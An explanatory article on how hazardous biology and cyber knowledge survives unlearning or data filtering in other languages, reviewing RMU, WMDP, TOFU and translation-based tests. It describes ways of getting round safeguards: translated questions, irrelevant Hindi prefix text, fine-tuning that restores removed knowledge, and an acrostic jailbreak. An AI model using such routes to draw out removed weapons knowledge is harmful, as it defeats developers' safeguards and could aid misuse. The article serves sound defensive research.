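# Cross-lingual leakage of hazardous knowledge after unlearning or data filtering

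## How hazardous knowledge is removed from a language model, and where language comes in

Cross-lingual leakage occurs when a language model still has knowledge that its developer removed, or kept out of the training text, in a different language. A large language model learns facts as well as grammar by training to predict which words come next in a very large amount of text. A small part of those facts could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers have methods for keeping that part out, but the finished model answers in dozens of languages. Research on removing knowledge has mostly stayed within one language, usually English, as Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues note in *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026). A model that fails to answer a question in English may still answer it in Hindi or Russian.

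### Refusing, unlearning and filtering

The most common safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, which could still answer but usually does not. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use and point out that attackers bypass it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one jailbreak worked inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid a forbidden word in the initial letters of a nonsense phrase. The model spelled out the word and began giving instructions, and refused only after finishing a grammatical sentence.

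Unlearning and data filtering both aim to produce a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, so that no prompt can draw it out. Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, until the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A pretraining data filter is a program that removes unwanted documents from the training data before the model is trained. Filtering is simpler in principle, because a model cannot memorise a document it was never trained on, but a developer who later finds a gap in the filter would have to train the model again from the start.

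Further training can undo both filtering and unlearning. Li and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on chosen text, can put filtered information back. They found the same weakness in their own unlearning method. After they removed cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B, a small open model, fine-tuning it on cybersecurity text restored its score. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Leakage through another language is easier for an attacker to exploit, because it requires only a translation, not computing power or access to the parameters.

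Leakage means that a developer tried to remove knowledge from a model and succeeded only in some languages. It also differs from a failure of refusal, in which the model has the knowledge in every language and refuses to share it in English but not in, for example, Zulu.

### How unlearning works

An unlearning run starts from two sets of examples. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it must keep. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general task as minimising the sum of a forget loss and a weighted retain loss. The forget loss is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss is small when it does well on the retain set. If the retain weight is too low, the model loses its general ability, and if it is too high, the model forgets very little.

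The ideal result would behave exactly like a reference model, meaning one that never had the forget set in its training. Building a reference model for a large commercial system would cost about as much as building the system, so researchers use it as a yardstick mainly in small experiments. (Fan and colleagues call it "Retrain" and use "reference model" for the model before unlearning, which is a trap for anyone who reads across this literature.)

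Li and colleagues designed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) specifically to remove hazardous knowledge. It interferes with how the model processes text internally. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers turn into an answer.

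Li and colleagues chose one layer fairly early in the stack, layer 7 in the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B, and kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. They drew a random direction u in the space of activations and held it fixed for the whole run. Then they fed in hazardous text and measured how far the activations h(t) of each token t lay from a target point along u:

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

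The number c fixes how far out the target lies. Since the direction is random, activations that move towards it lose their connection with the subject of the text, and they also grow so large that the later layers have trouble processing them. Harmless text went through both the changing model and the frozen copy, whose activations are h₀(t), and the retain loss measured the difference:

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

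Training then adjusted parameters in the chosen layer and the two layers before it so as to shrink the total:

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

Here α is the weight on harmless text, set to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. After RMU, the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts broke the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version.

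The removal also affected subject matter close to the forget text. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of MMLU, which is introductory material, dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%. The two losses don't determine whether the effect also spreads to other languages. The forget text for biology came from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and the retain text came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both are overwhelmingly English. RMU scrambles a Hindi passage about the same virus only to the extent that the passage's early-layer activations resemble those of the English papers. Otherwise, the model processes the passage more or less as before.

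Two other methods recur in the multilingual experiments, and both act on the probability of the model's answers. Gradient difference minimises the usual prediction loss on the retain set minus the same loss on the forget set, which makes correct answers more likely on the retain set and less likely on the forget set. The forget-set loss can grow without limit, so training for too long can leave the model producing gibberish.

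SimNPO (simple negative preference optimisation), proposed by Fan and colleagues, replaces the subtracted term with one that levels off at zero, so training pushes an answer's probability down less strongly as the answer becomes improbable. For a question x and an answer y of |y| tokens, the term is −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x)), where π is the model's probability for the answer, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Dividing by |y| keeps training from focusing on long answers at the expense of short ones.

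### Why researchers use stand-ins

A public list of questions and answers about building a weapon would help someone build one. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published along with RMU, avoids this problem by testing the precursors, close neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Specialists worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field and wrote questions based on that. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and reviewers removed anything they judged sensitive.

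This approach assumes that a model that fails on questions close to the dangerous ones will fail on the dangerous ones too. Li and colleagues could test this in biology because reviewers had set aside 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the dangerous ones, though it comes from one small model working in English. Low scores are also easier to interpret than high ones, since a model that answers well may still be unable to combine the pieces into a working plan.

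In chemistry, WMDP has so far been used only to measure knowledge. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemical knowledge because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability. Zephyr-7B therefore scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after RMU.

*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), does not test hazardous knowledge, but it makes certain where the tested knowledge came from. The researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers about details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because these people are invented, no model can have learned about them in its original training. The researchers fine-tune a model on the profiles, make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare the result with a reference model fine-tuned only on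 the others. This comparison isn't possible for an existing model's knowledge of real virology, because nobody can list every document the model learned it from.

TOFU sacrifices realism, because a model learns about an invented novelist from twenty short exchanges, repeated a few times, whereas it learns virology from a mass of overlapping texts. Maini and colleagues expect rare facts to be easier to remove without harming the rest of the model. Even so, none of the four basic methods they tried, including gradient difference, achieved effective unlearning, even though they tested only in English.

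### One fact in several languages

A multilingual model stores at least some of its knowledge in a form shared between languages. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages and found that the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The model combined these into the concept of largeness, then expressed it in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

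According to *When Meanings Meet* (2026), several research groups have proposed that a model maps the input language into a shared space of concepts, processes it there, and maps the result into the output language. The dominance of English in training data does not seem to cause this shared space, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar one in a GPT-2 model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

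A model can lose a fact when it converts from that space into the language of its answer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA2, an older model. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model reached "Ottawa", in English, partway through its processing, but then answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Experiments in ten languages in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) suggest a similar division, in which the representations of a fact's subject and relation serve many languages but the step that extracts the answer is specific to one.

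Shared and language-specific features are probably less clearly separated than this suggests. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), whose full title ends with the word "Everywhere", cites earlier work in which about a quarter of the neurons active in Japanese tasks were also active in Chinese ones. Sharing is a matter of degree and varies with the pair of languages.

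A model may recall a fact better in some languages than in others even before anyone tries to remove it. For *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers taught the model Gemma-2-9B a set of facts in English and then tested it in several languages. Before any unlearning, it scored 97 in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 12 in Chinese in a single run. If the researchers had then unlearned the facts in English and tested the model in Chinese, a failure to answer would have been almost no evidence that the unlearning had worked. Careful experiments therefore compare each language's score after unlearning with its score before.

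### Two routes to leakage

Unlearning leaks across languages when removing knowledge in one language does not remove it in others. If the English and Hindi forms of a question draw on the same parameters, an update that disrupts one also disrupts the other. If the parameters overlap only in part, training can satisfy an English forget loss by breaking the link between English wording and the concept, while leaving the concept accessible through Hindi wording. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that overlap may let forgetting transfer, and that incomplete alignment can leave traces in other languages after removal has succeeded in the source language, the one in which the forget examples are written. A developer who checks only the English score has no reason to continue once it is low. Farashah and colleagues translated TOFU into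 ten languages, unlearned in one at a time, and found that the effect stayed mostly in the language of removal.

A filter leaks hazardous documents when it fails to recognise them. Its recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, which can differ between languages. If the training text contains n hazardous documents in some language and the filter has recall r there, then n(1 − r) of them remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training text contains 1,000 hazardous documents in English and 100 in Russian, and that the filter's recall is 95% in English and 10% in Russian. The filter then lets through 50 English documents and 90 Russian ones, so most of the hazardous documents that reach the model are in Russian, even though there were ten times as many in English before filtering. A developer who measured recall only in English would not detect the Russian leak.

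How much the model learns from the documents that filtering misses is less certain. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) hypothesizes that how often a fact appears in the training text plays a central role in whether a model can recall it, which would make a few missed documents fairly harmless. But it also reports correct recall of some rare facts, apparently helped by transfer from other languages.

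Shared representations therefore help with unlearning but make filtering harder. The more two languages share, the more an English deletion should affect the other language, and the more easily a model should be able to use knowledge from a missed Russian document in an English answer. Anthropic makes the second point more generally, suggesting that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it when speaking another. If larger models do share more, the danger may shift over time from deletions that don't carry over to other languages to documents that filters miss. This is a guess based on a comparison of two models, and the languages with the least training text may not follow the pattern at all.

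### Learned, unlearned, asked and answered

Saying that a model forgot a fact in Hindi can mean several things. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language in which a model learned a fact from the languages of the unlearning examples, the question and the answer. A held-out language has no unlearning examples and is used only for testing. If a model learned a fact from an English paper and its developer used English examples to unlearn it, a tester can ask about the fact in Hindi and look for an answer in either Hindi or English, and the two results may differ.

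Even before unlearning, results differ greatly between tests that translate only the question and tests that also translate the answer. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families on facts in a single language and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average gain was 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the fine-tuning language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were. The two kinds of test measure different things, so their results are not directly comparable.

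No single party controls all four languages. A developer who uses unlearning chooses the language of the forget examples. A developer who filters training data has to consider the language in which the model learns the hazardous knowledge, because a document the filter missed may be in Russian even if every later question is in English. A person trying to misuse the model chooses the languages of the question and the answer, and can keep trying combinations until one works.

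## Biosecurity questions translated and put to unlearned models

A few experiments have asked unlearned models the WMDP questions, which cover hazardous subjects, in languages other than English. These experiments come closer to testing real hazardous knowledge than any test on invented authors. The method was first used on a harmless subject, the Harry Potter novels.

### The Harry Potter test

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, to forget the world of Harry Potter. They trained it on text in which generic wording replaced everything specific to the books. They then gave the model the openings of passages about the characters and had GPT-4 grade each continuation from 0 to 3 for signs of familiarity with the series. The model's familiarity score was the average over all continuations, with a grade of 3 counted as 1, a grade of 2 as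 0.2 and anything lower as 0. The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the measurement with prompts that GPT-4 had translated into Spanish and Russian. None of the 17 earlier works in its survey had tested unlearning in another language. In both languages, the original and unlearned models showed much less familiarity than in English, and the unlearned model still scored lower than the original. (The paper shows the Spanish and Russian scores only in a bar chart.) Lynch and colleagues take the gap between the models as a sign that the forgetting carried over, but warn that the original model did too badly in these languages for a firm conclusion. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* classes Llama 2 as English-only, which would explain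 the original model's low scores in Spanish and Russian.

Changing the test format while staying in English recovered far more knowledge than translation did. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and better on questions with short written answers. The familiarity score is higher when a model uses vocabulary from the books, which the unlearning had trained it to avoid, so the model could score low with its knowledge nearly intact.

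Translation has since become a routine check, usually on a small scale. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) each test their methods with three attacks, one of which translates TOFU's questions about invented authors, only into French.

### WMDP in eleven languages

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran the test on hazardous subjects. They used two small models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU lowers the probability of the forget text and penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions on the retain set. They applied each method to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and, separately, to Wikipedia's biology articles. They adjusted the settings until a model scored below 20% on the subject it was supposed to forget while keeping at least moderate general ability (above 50% on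 MMLU and above 5 on a ten-point conversation test).

They then translated the questions and answer options into French, German, Hindi, Korean, Arabic, Czech, Bengali, Vietnamese, Turkish, Telugu and Farsi. These include high-resource languages, widely used ones, and some that an earlier study of toxic text had found to be semantically distant from English. For comparison, they reworded the English questions in 14 other ways, such as turning them into poems or conversations, replacing technical terms with everyday words, or putting irrelevant text in front. They also tried five-shot prompting, which puts five answered questions before the real one. The examples came from one of 17 unrelated exam subjects, such as jurisprudence or high-school physics.

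Of the 42 variants, Doshi and Stickland publish only the highest-scoring one for each unlearned model, so there is no table of results by language. Two models, two methods and three bodies of material give twelve cases. Translation was the most effective variant in five of them, and five-shot prompting, which shows the model five solved problems in English, was the most effective in another five. Simplifying the technical terms was the most effective in one case, and in the remaining case no variant scored higher than the unmodified English question.

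The winning languages were Hindi (twice), Bengali, Telugu and Farsi. No European language won, which fits the idea that English unlearning reaches distant languages least. However, we can infer little from the list of winners about how far behind French or German came.

The largest increase Doshi and Stickland report is 1,750%, for cybersecurity questions put to Llama-3-8B in Farsi after unlearning with LLMU. The score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

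### Blank answers and wrong answers

Models score that far below chance when they give no usable answer to most questions, because Doshi and Stickland count a missing answer as wrong. Translating a question into Hindi can therefore raise the score either by drawing out knowledge that the English version did not, or just by making the model name an option more often.

Their figures make it possible to separate the two, since they also give the accuracy on answered questions alone. Dividing the overall accuracy by that figure gives the share of questions the model answered. After RMU, Zephyr-7B answered about 37% of the biology questions in English and 91% in Hindi. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was lower in Hindi, at 32.1% compared with 39.1% in English.

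*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives every unusable answer 25% credit, the average score for a guess. The last column of the table applies this rule to Doshi and Stickland's WMDP biology results. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 66.3% on these questions in English and Llama-3-8B 71.0%.

| Model and method | Most effective variant | Correct: English → variant | Answered: English → variant | Correct, with blanks as guesses: English → variant |
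|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | Bengali | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 37% → 31% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 30% → 31% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 27% → 43% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | Five-shot, elementary mathematics | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 27% → 29% |

Most of the apparent recovery disappears. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, the apparent doubling of the score in Hindi shrinks to a gain of about one percentage point, roughly the sampling error for 1,273 questions. Doshi and Stickland used the unlearned Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues, who had already measured its English score at 31.2% with a scoring rule that always takes the most probable option. On that evidence, the model did no better in Hindi than in English.

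Llama-3-8B after LLMU, by contrast, got 37.4% of the Hindi questions right even with every blank counted as wrong, which guessing can't explain. In Hindi, the model gave knowledge that it almost never gave in English. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* lists Hindi among the languages that Llama 3 covers, so the model had a fair chance of understanding the questions. The cybersecurity result in Farsi also suggests leakage when blanks are counted as guesses, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 33%, compared with 46.6% for the original model in English.

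But even this leak may have little to do with language itself. On the few English questions that Llama-3-8B answered after LLMU, it was right 59% of the time. And when the forget set was Wikipedia's biology articles, giving the unlearned model five answered chemistry questions in English raised its score from 11.7% to 39.6%. LLMU seems to have taught the model to stop answering questions that look a certain way, and changing the language is one of several ways to make them look different. LLMU also lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2%.

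Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned the unlearned models on ordinary web text with no special connection to biology. Accuracy on the English WMDP biology questions returned to between 65.7% and 72.7%, close to its level before unlearning. This suggests that Zephyr-7B still held nearly all of this knowledge after RMU, although neither Hindi nor any other variant of the questions recovered more than a trace of it. A low score on translated questions is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge.

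### Eight methods, and Hindi text before an English question

Jang and colleagues extended the comparison to eight unlearning methods and three families of models, again using WMDP's biology questions. Their prompting techniques included translation and most of the others that Doshi and Stickland had used. For RMU and two other methods, no prompting technique changed accuracy significantly, and general ability stayed close to that of the original models. Four more methods also resisted the prompting techniques, but their models had lost general ability, which may explain part of the resistance.

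The exception was the Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) method. After ELM, Zephyr-7B scored around 30%, but when Jang and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text before each English question, it scored 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. Linear probes showed the same pattern, recovering the right answers from the model's activations when the Hindi text was present. With RMU, the probes recovered nothing useful with or without the Hindi text.

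The questions and answers weren't in Hindi, so this isn't cross-lingual leakage in the usual sense. It does mean that a developer can't test languages one at a time and assume that mixtures of them are safe. Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi text has this effect, but suggest that how the model splits it into tokens may disturb what ELM trained it to do. They also conclude that output formatting explains many recoveries reported in earlier work better than surviving knowledge does, which agrees with the recalculated table.

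### Refusals in Spanish and Russian

In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that removal with their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), holds across languages. TRU combines unlearning with a form of refusal training. They gave each forget example to DeepSeek-reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning, and had it explain why the request fell within the forbidden subject and then decline politely. TRU trains the target model to reproduce this reasoning and refusal, and also applies gradient difference to the hazardous text with a small weight. They expect the trained model to recognise a question's subject even in wording or a language absent from the forget set.

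GPT-4 translated WMDP questions into Spanish and Russian, and Zephyr-7B responded to them after unlearning with TRU. DeepSeek-reasoner graded the replies from 0 to 10 on how well they avoided the forbidden content, how clearly they refused, and how helpfully they offered another topic. The average score was 7.01 in English. It was 0.24 lower in Spanish and 0.47 lower in Russian.

These ratings compare TRU in English with TRU in translation, and they mostly measure the quality of a refusal. Gradient difference on its own received 0 on all three counts because it answered every question with gibberish, even though gibberish reveals nothing hazardous. On the usual multiple-choice test in English, Zephyr-7B scored 32.7% on the biology questions after TRU, slightly more than after RMU. TRU also lowered the model's MMLU score further, to 45.8% against 57.1% for RMU. Liao and colleagues' result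 is good evidence that a trained refusal can carry over to Spanish and Russian, two high-resource European languages. They report no multiple-choice accuracy for either language, so it remains unclear whether the knowledge behind the refusal is gone in those languages.

Liao and colleagues also print a few replies to Spanish questions from models unlearned with older methods, including RMU. These models responded to English questions with strings of meaningless characters but to Spanish ones with fluent sentences. The replies don't support the paper's conclusion that the Spanish questions brought the unwanted knowledge back. One digresses to a patient's operation, another to New York's mental health law, and a third describes a family of bacteria that doesn't exist. The replies were also almost entirely in English, an instance of language confusion, in which a model answers in a language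 other than the one asked for.

The examples suggest that the disruption did not carry over to Spanish. The Spanish questions apparently did not resemble the English forget texts closely enough to trigger the same collapse. Without that collapse, a more capable model might have answered correctly. Zephyr-7B may have been unable to answer these questions in Spanish even before unlearning, but Liao and colleagues do not show its earlier output.

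### How far the translated tests reach

Doshi and Stickland give the original models' accuracy in English only, so none of the translated WMDP results can be compared with accuracy in the same language before unlearning. Llama-3-8B scored 37.4% in Hindi after unlearning. If the original model would have scored 45%, most of what it could do in Hindi survived, but if it would have scored 65%, a good part was lost.

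The multiple-choice format can also distort scores. Liao and colleagues found that some unlearned models give nearly the same output for every question and tend to choose option A. When they moved all the right answers from A to D, the measured success of gradient difference rose from 76% to 100%, although the model had not changed. A translated prompt might change which letter a model favours and move its score by a few points. This probably couldn't produce a score of 37%, because a model that always picks the same letter scores close to 25%. Shuffling the options in each language would settle whether a preference for one letter affects the results.

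Choosing a letter is also easier than writing an answer. A model can recognise the right option in Hindi without being able to explain it in Hindi, and Skow and colleagues' results suggest that the difference is large. Translated WMDP scores may therefore overstate what someone could learn from open-ended questions asked and answered in Hindi, but may understate what they could learn by asking in Hindi for an answer in English.

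Translation errors mostly hide leakage, since a model can fail a garbled question even when it retains the relevant knowledge. Neither Doshi and Stickland nor Liao and colleagues describe checking their translations. For TOFU, Farashah and colleagues had native speakers examine 100 machine-translated items per language from each of their two datasets, and the speakers found the meaning intact. Farashah and colleagues point out that the sentences were easy to translate because they were very short. Virology questions are longer and full of specialised terms.

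A physics test gives some idea of the translation error rate for scientific text. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), GPT-4o translated the test's 30 questions into 53 languages and then back into English. The back-translations revealed missing content in 30 of the 1,590 translated questions (about 2%), spread over 20 languages. Errors at that rate would hardly change a WMDP score, but the rate for advanced biology in Telugu could be much higher. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for its own ten-language benchmark, which would also suit WMDP. The translating model works from a structured statement of the fact as well as the English question, then translates its version back without seeing the original, and a second model reviews every item against both.

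All three translated WMDP studies tested Zephyr-7B, and none used a model larger than eight billion parameters. RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B may not carry over to larger models, even in English. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored at least 61% on each of five WMDP accuracy measures after RMU, whereas Zephyr-7B scored between 26% and 52%. Larger models also tend to know more in more languages, so there is more knowledge that could leak. None of the three studies tested models on translated WMDP chemistry questions.

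Finally, the WMDP questions may cover knowledge that the texts supplied for unlearning never contained. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched those texts for distinctive words from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They read five of the cybersecurity matches and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge, while the other four used the word in an unrelated sense. From this they estimated that the texts could have taught a model the answers to perhaps 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

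Five questions are weak evidence for that estimate, and none of them came from biology, where the word overlap is twice as high. If the problem does extend to biology, a low score in any language would be harder to interpret. A method that removed only what the forget texts contain would leave many answers in place, in English as much as in Hindi. Hu and colleagues suggest that RMU lowers WMDP scores so much because it disrupts the model's handling of the whole field, regardless of where a particular fact came from. A gap between languages would then reflect how far that disruption spreads, rather than whether a deleted fact is gone in every language. To study deletion itself, researchers need facts whose origin they control.

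## Planted facts removed in one language and tested in others

With invented facts, like those in TOFU, researchers can control what a model learns and the language in which it learns each fact. The two main multilingual experiments of this kind used false news stories and invented authors. Both subjects are much simpler than virology, and both models had only eight billion parameters.

### False claims in nine languages

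Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, took summaries of 100 real news articles and made a false version of each by inserting false information. (A revised version of the paper, *Learn and Unlearn* (2025), appeared at EMNLP with the same main conclusions.) In one false summary, AI-made artworks for a museum exhibition contained hidden messages meant to influence visitors. GPT-4o expanded each true summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20. A translation model then translated the false articles into four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource ones (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian).

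Lu and Koehn fine-tuned nine copies of Llama-3-8B on all 10,000 true articles in English and the 2,000 false ones in one language per copy. When the false articles are in Hausa, for example, the training text resembles what remains after a filter removes harmful documents in English but misses those in Hausa. Lu and Koehn then asked each copy 100 questions about the false claims in each of the nine languages, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the claim. A tenth model, trained only on the true articles, almost never produced one of the false claims.

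The claims spread between languages before any unlearning. At least 60 of 100 answers contained the claim when the question was in the same language as the false articles. When the question was in a different language and both languages were high-resource, often more than 40 did. The figures for low-resource languages are not quite consistent. Lu and Koehn state that false articles in any language affected at least 20 answers to English questions, but also that claims planted in Hausa appeared in 82 answers to Hausa questions and at most 11 answers in any other language. By either figure, the Hausa claims would appear far more often in answers to Hausa questions than in answers to English ones.

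### The choice of unlearning language

For unlearning, Lu and Koehn used gradient difference on newly written articles about the same events, so that the model had to unlearn the claim and not just a particular wording. They translated the false articles, which formed the forget set, but kept the true articles in the retain set in English. They stopped a run early if the quality of answers about the real news fell by more than 20%.

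When the false articles were originally in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. It worked less well on claims planted in the other eight languages. The table shows the change in the number of false answers for each choice of forget set.

| Language of the forget set | English questions | Questions in the claims' original language | Other high-resource questions | Other low-resource questions |
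|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
| The claims' original language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | No separate figure | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half original | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

After unlearning in English, almost half of the false answers remained in the language of the original documents, and further training in English did not remove them.

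The twenty other languages ranged from Spanish and Japanese to Kabyle and Lingala, and excluded English and the languages of the false articles. Unlearning reduced false answers in the three of the twenty that Lu and Koehn checked. Elsewhere, false answers became more common. If 20 in 100 answers to low-resource questions contained a false claim beforehand, a 117% rise would bring that to about 43.

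### Whether unlearning pushes knowledge into other languages

Lu and Koehn conclude that unlearning can hide a claim behind a "language barrier" instead of removing it. They argue that learning gradually makes a model's knowledge consistent across languages, whereas unlearning quickly produces shortcuts that suppress a claim in only one language. In their account, the claim then moves to the parts of the model that serve other languages.

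Their results clearly show that a claim can survive in other languages, but give much less support to the idea that unlearning moves it there or strengthens it. Lu and Koehn did not look inside the model, and the retain set could also explain the increases. Its true articles covered the same 100 events as the false ones, so training on the true articles may have revived the false details the model had learned. False answers to English questions rose in both runs without English forget articles and fell in both runs with them, as expected if the retain set revived the claims and English forget articles counteracted this. A run using only the retain set would separate the two explanations, but Lu and Koehn report none.

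Other experiments show little sign of such increases. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* varied the language in which Qwen2.5-7B learned facts about invented authors, the language of unlearning and the language of the questions, with five options for each. Across the 125 combinations, most scores fell, and the largest increase was 6 points out of 100, with a margin of error of 5. Farashah and colleagues, who ran the second main experiment, tested 90 pairs of different languages with gradient difference. The forgotten answers did not become more probable in any pair, but their probabilities started at 0.90 or higher and had little room to rise. Neither study unlearned in twenty languages at once, the setting in which Lu and Koehn saw the largest increases, so that result still needs to be replicated.

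### Why English and the original language work on different questions

Unlearning in English worked better for questions in high-resource languages, while unlearning in the language of the false articles worked better for those in low-resource languages. Lu and Koehn attribute this to the language the model answered in before unlearning. When they asked in a high-resource language about false claims, 62% of the answers contained English and 30% contained the language of the false articles, with some answers able to count toward both. Answers to questions in low-resource languages more often contained the language of the false articles.

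Suppose the false articles were in Armenian. The model would often answer a German question about them in English, so making the claim improbable in English text would block many of these answers. It would be more likely to answer a Hausa question partly in Armenian, which English unlearning affects less. Lu and Koehn infer that the model answers questions in high-resource languages using knowledge it has transferred between languages, and questions in low-resource languages using knowledge still tied to the original text.

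This explanation fits the pattern, but Lu and Koehn didn't test it directly, for example by checking whether unlearning in English mainly removed answers that had been in English. Damage to the model may also partly explain the result. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 and tested it on translated mathematics and science questions. Unlearning in the original language cut accuracy from 0.64 to 0.26 in Urdu and from 0.30 to 0.07 in Hausa. A model that has lost much of its ability in Urdu will repeat fewer false claims in Urdu. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in Chinese also fell, from 0.77 to 0.30, while false answers in high-resource languages hardly changed.

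The mixture of English and the original language worked most convincingly of the four. It removed nearly all false answers and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.92 in English and 0.63 in Urdu.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* reports a more extreme case of damage outside the unlearning language. After one unlearning run in Arabic, the model was tested on facts it was supposed to keep. Its answers scored 0.596 for overlap with the correct text in Arabic, but only 0.030 on average in other languages. A drop in correct answers about the removed facts in another language therefore counts as transferred forgetting only if the model still answers other questions in that language correctly.

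### Invented authors in ten languages

Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on facts about TOFU's 200 invented authors. The model learned every fact in ten languages: English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They had it unlearn two authors in one language at a time, then tested it in all ten. They also trained a reference model on the other 198 authors.

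They measured the average probability per token that the model assigned to the correct answer, calculated as P(a|q)^(1/|a|) for an answer a of |a| tokens to a question q. When tested in English on the authors to be forgotten, the model scored 0.98 before unlearning. It scored 0.00 after gradient difference in English, 0.32 after gradient difference in French, and 0.78 after gradient difference in Hindi. The reference model scored 0.09 because parts of any answer are easy to guess.

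Residual access is the share of the original gap between the trained model and the reference model that remains after unlearning:

residual access = (probability after unlearning − reference) / (probability before unlearning − reference)

This gives (0.78 − 0.09) / (0.98 − 0.09), or 78%, for English answers after unlearning in Hindi, and 26% after unlearning in French. The same table shows how unlearning in English affected answers in the other nine languages, which is the more common case in practice.

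| Language | Before | Reference model | After English unlearning | Residual access in this language | Residual access in English after unlearning in this language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 16% | 26% |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 23% | 28% |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 24% | 22% |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 45% | 40% |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 56% | 67% |
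| Hebrew | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 62% | 61% |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 65% | 66% |
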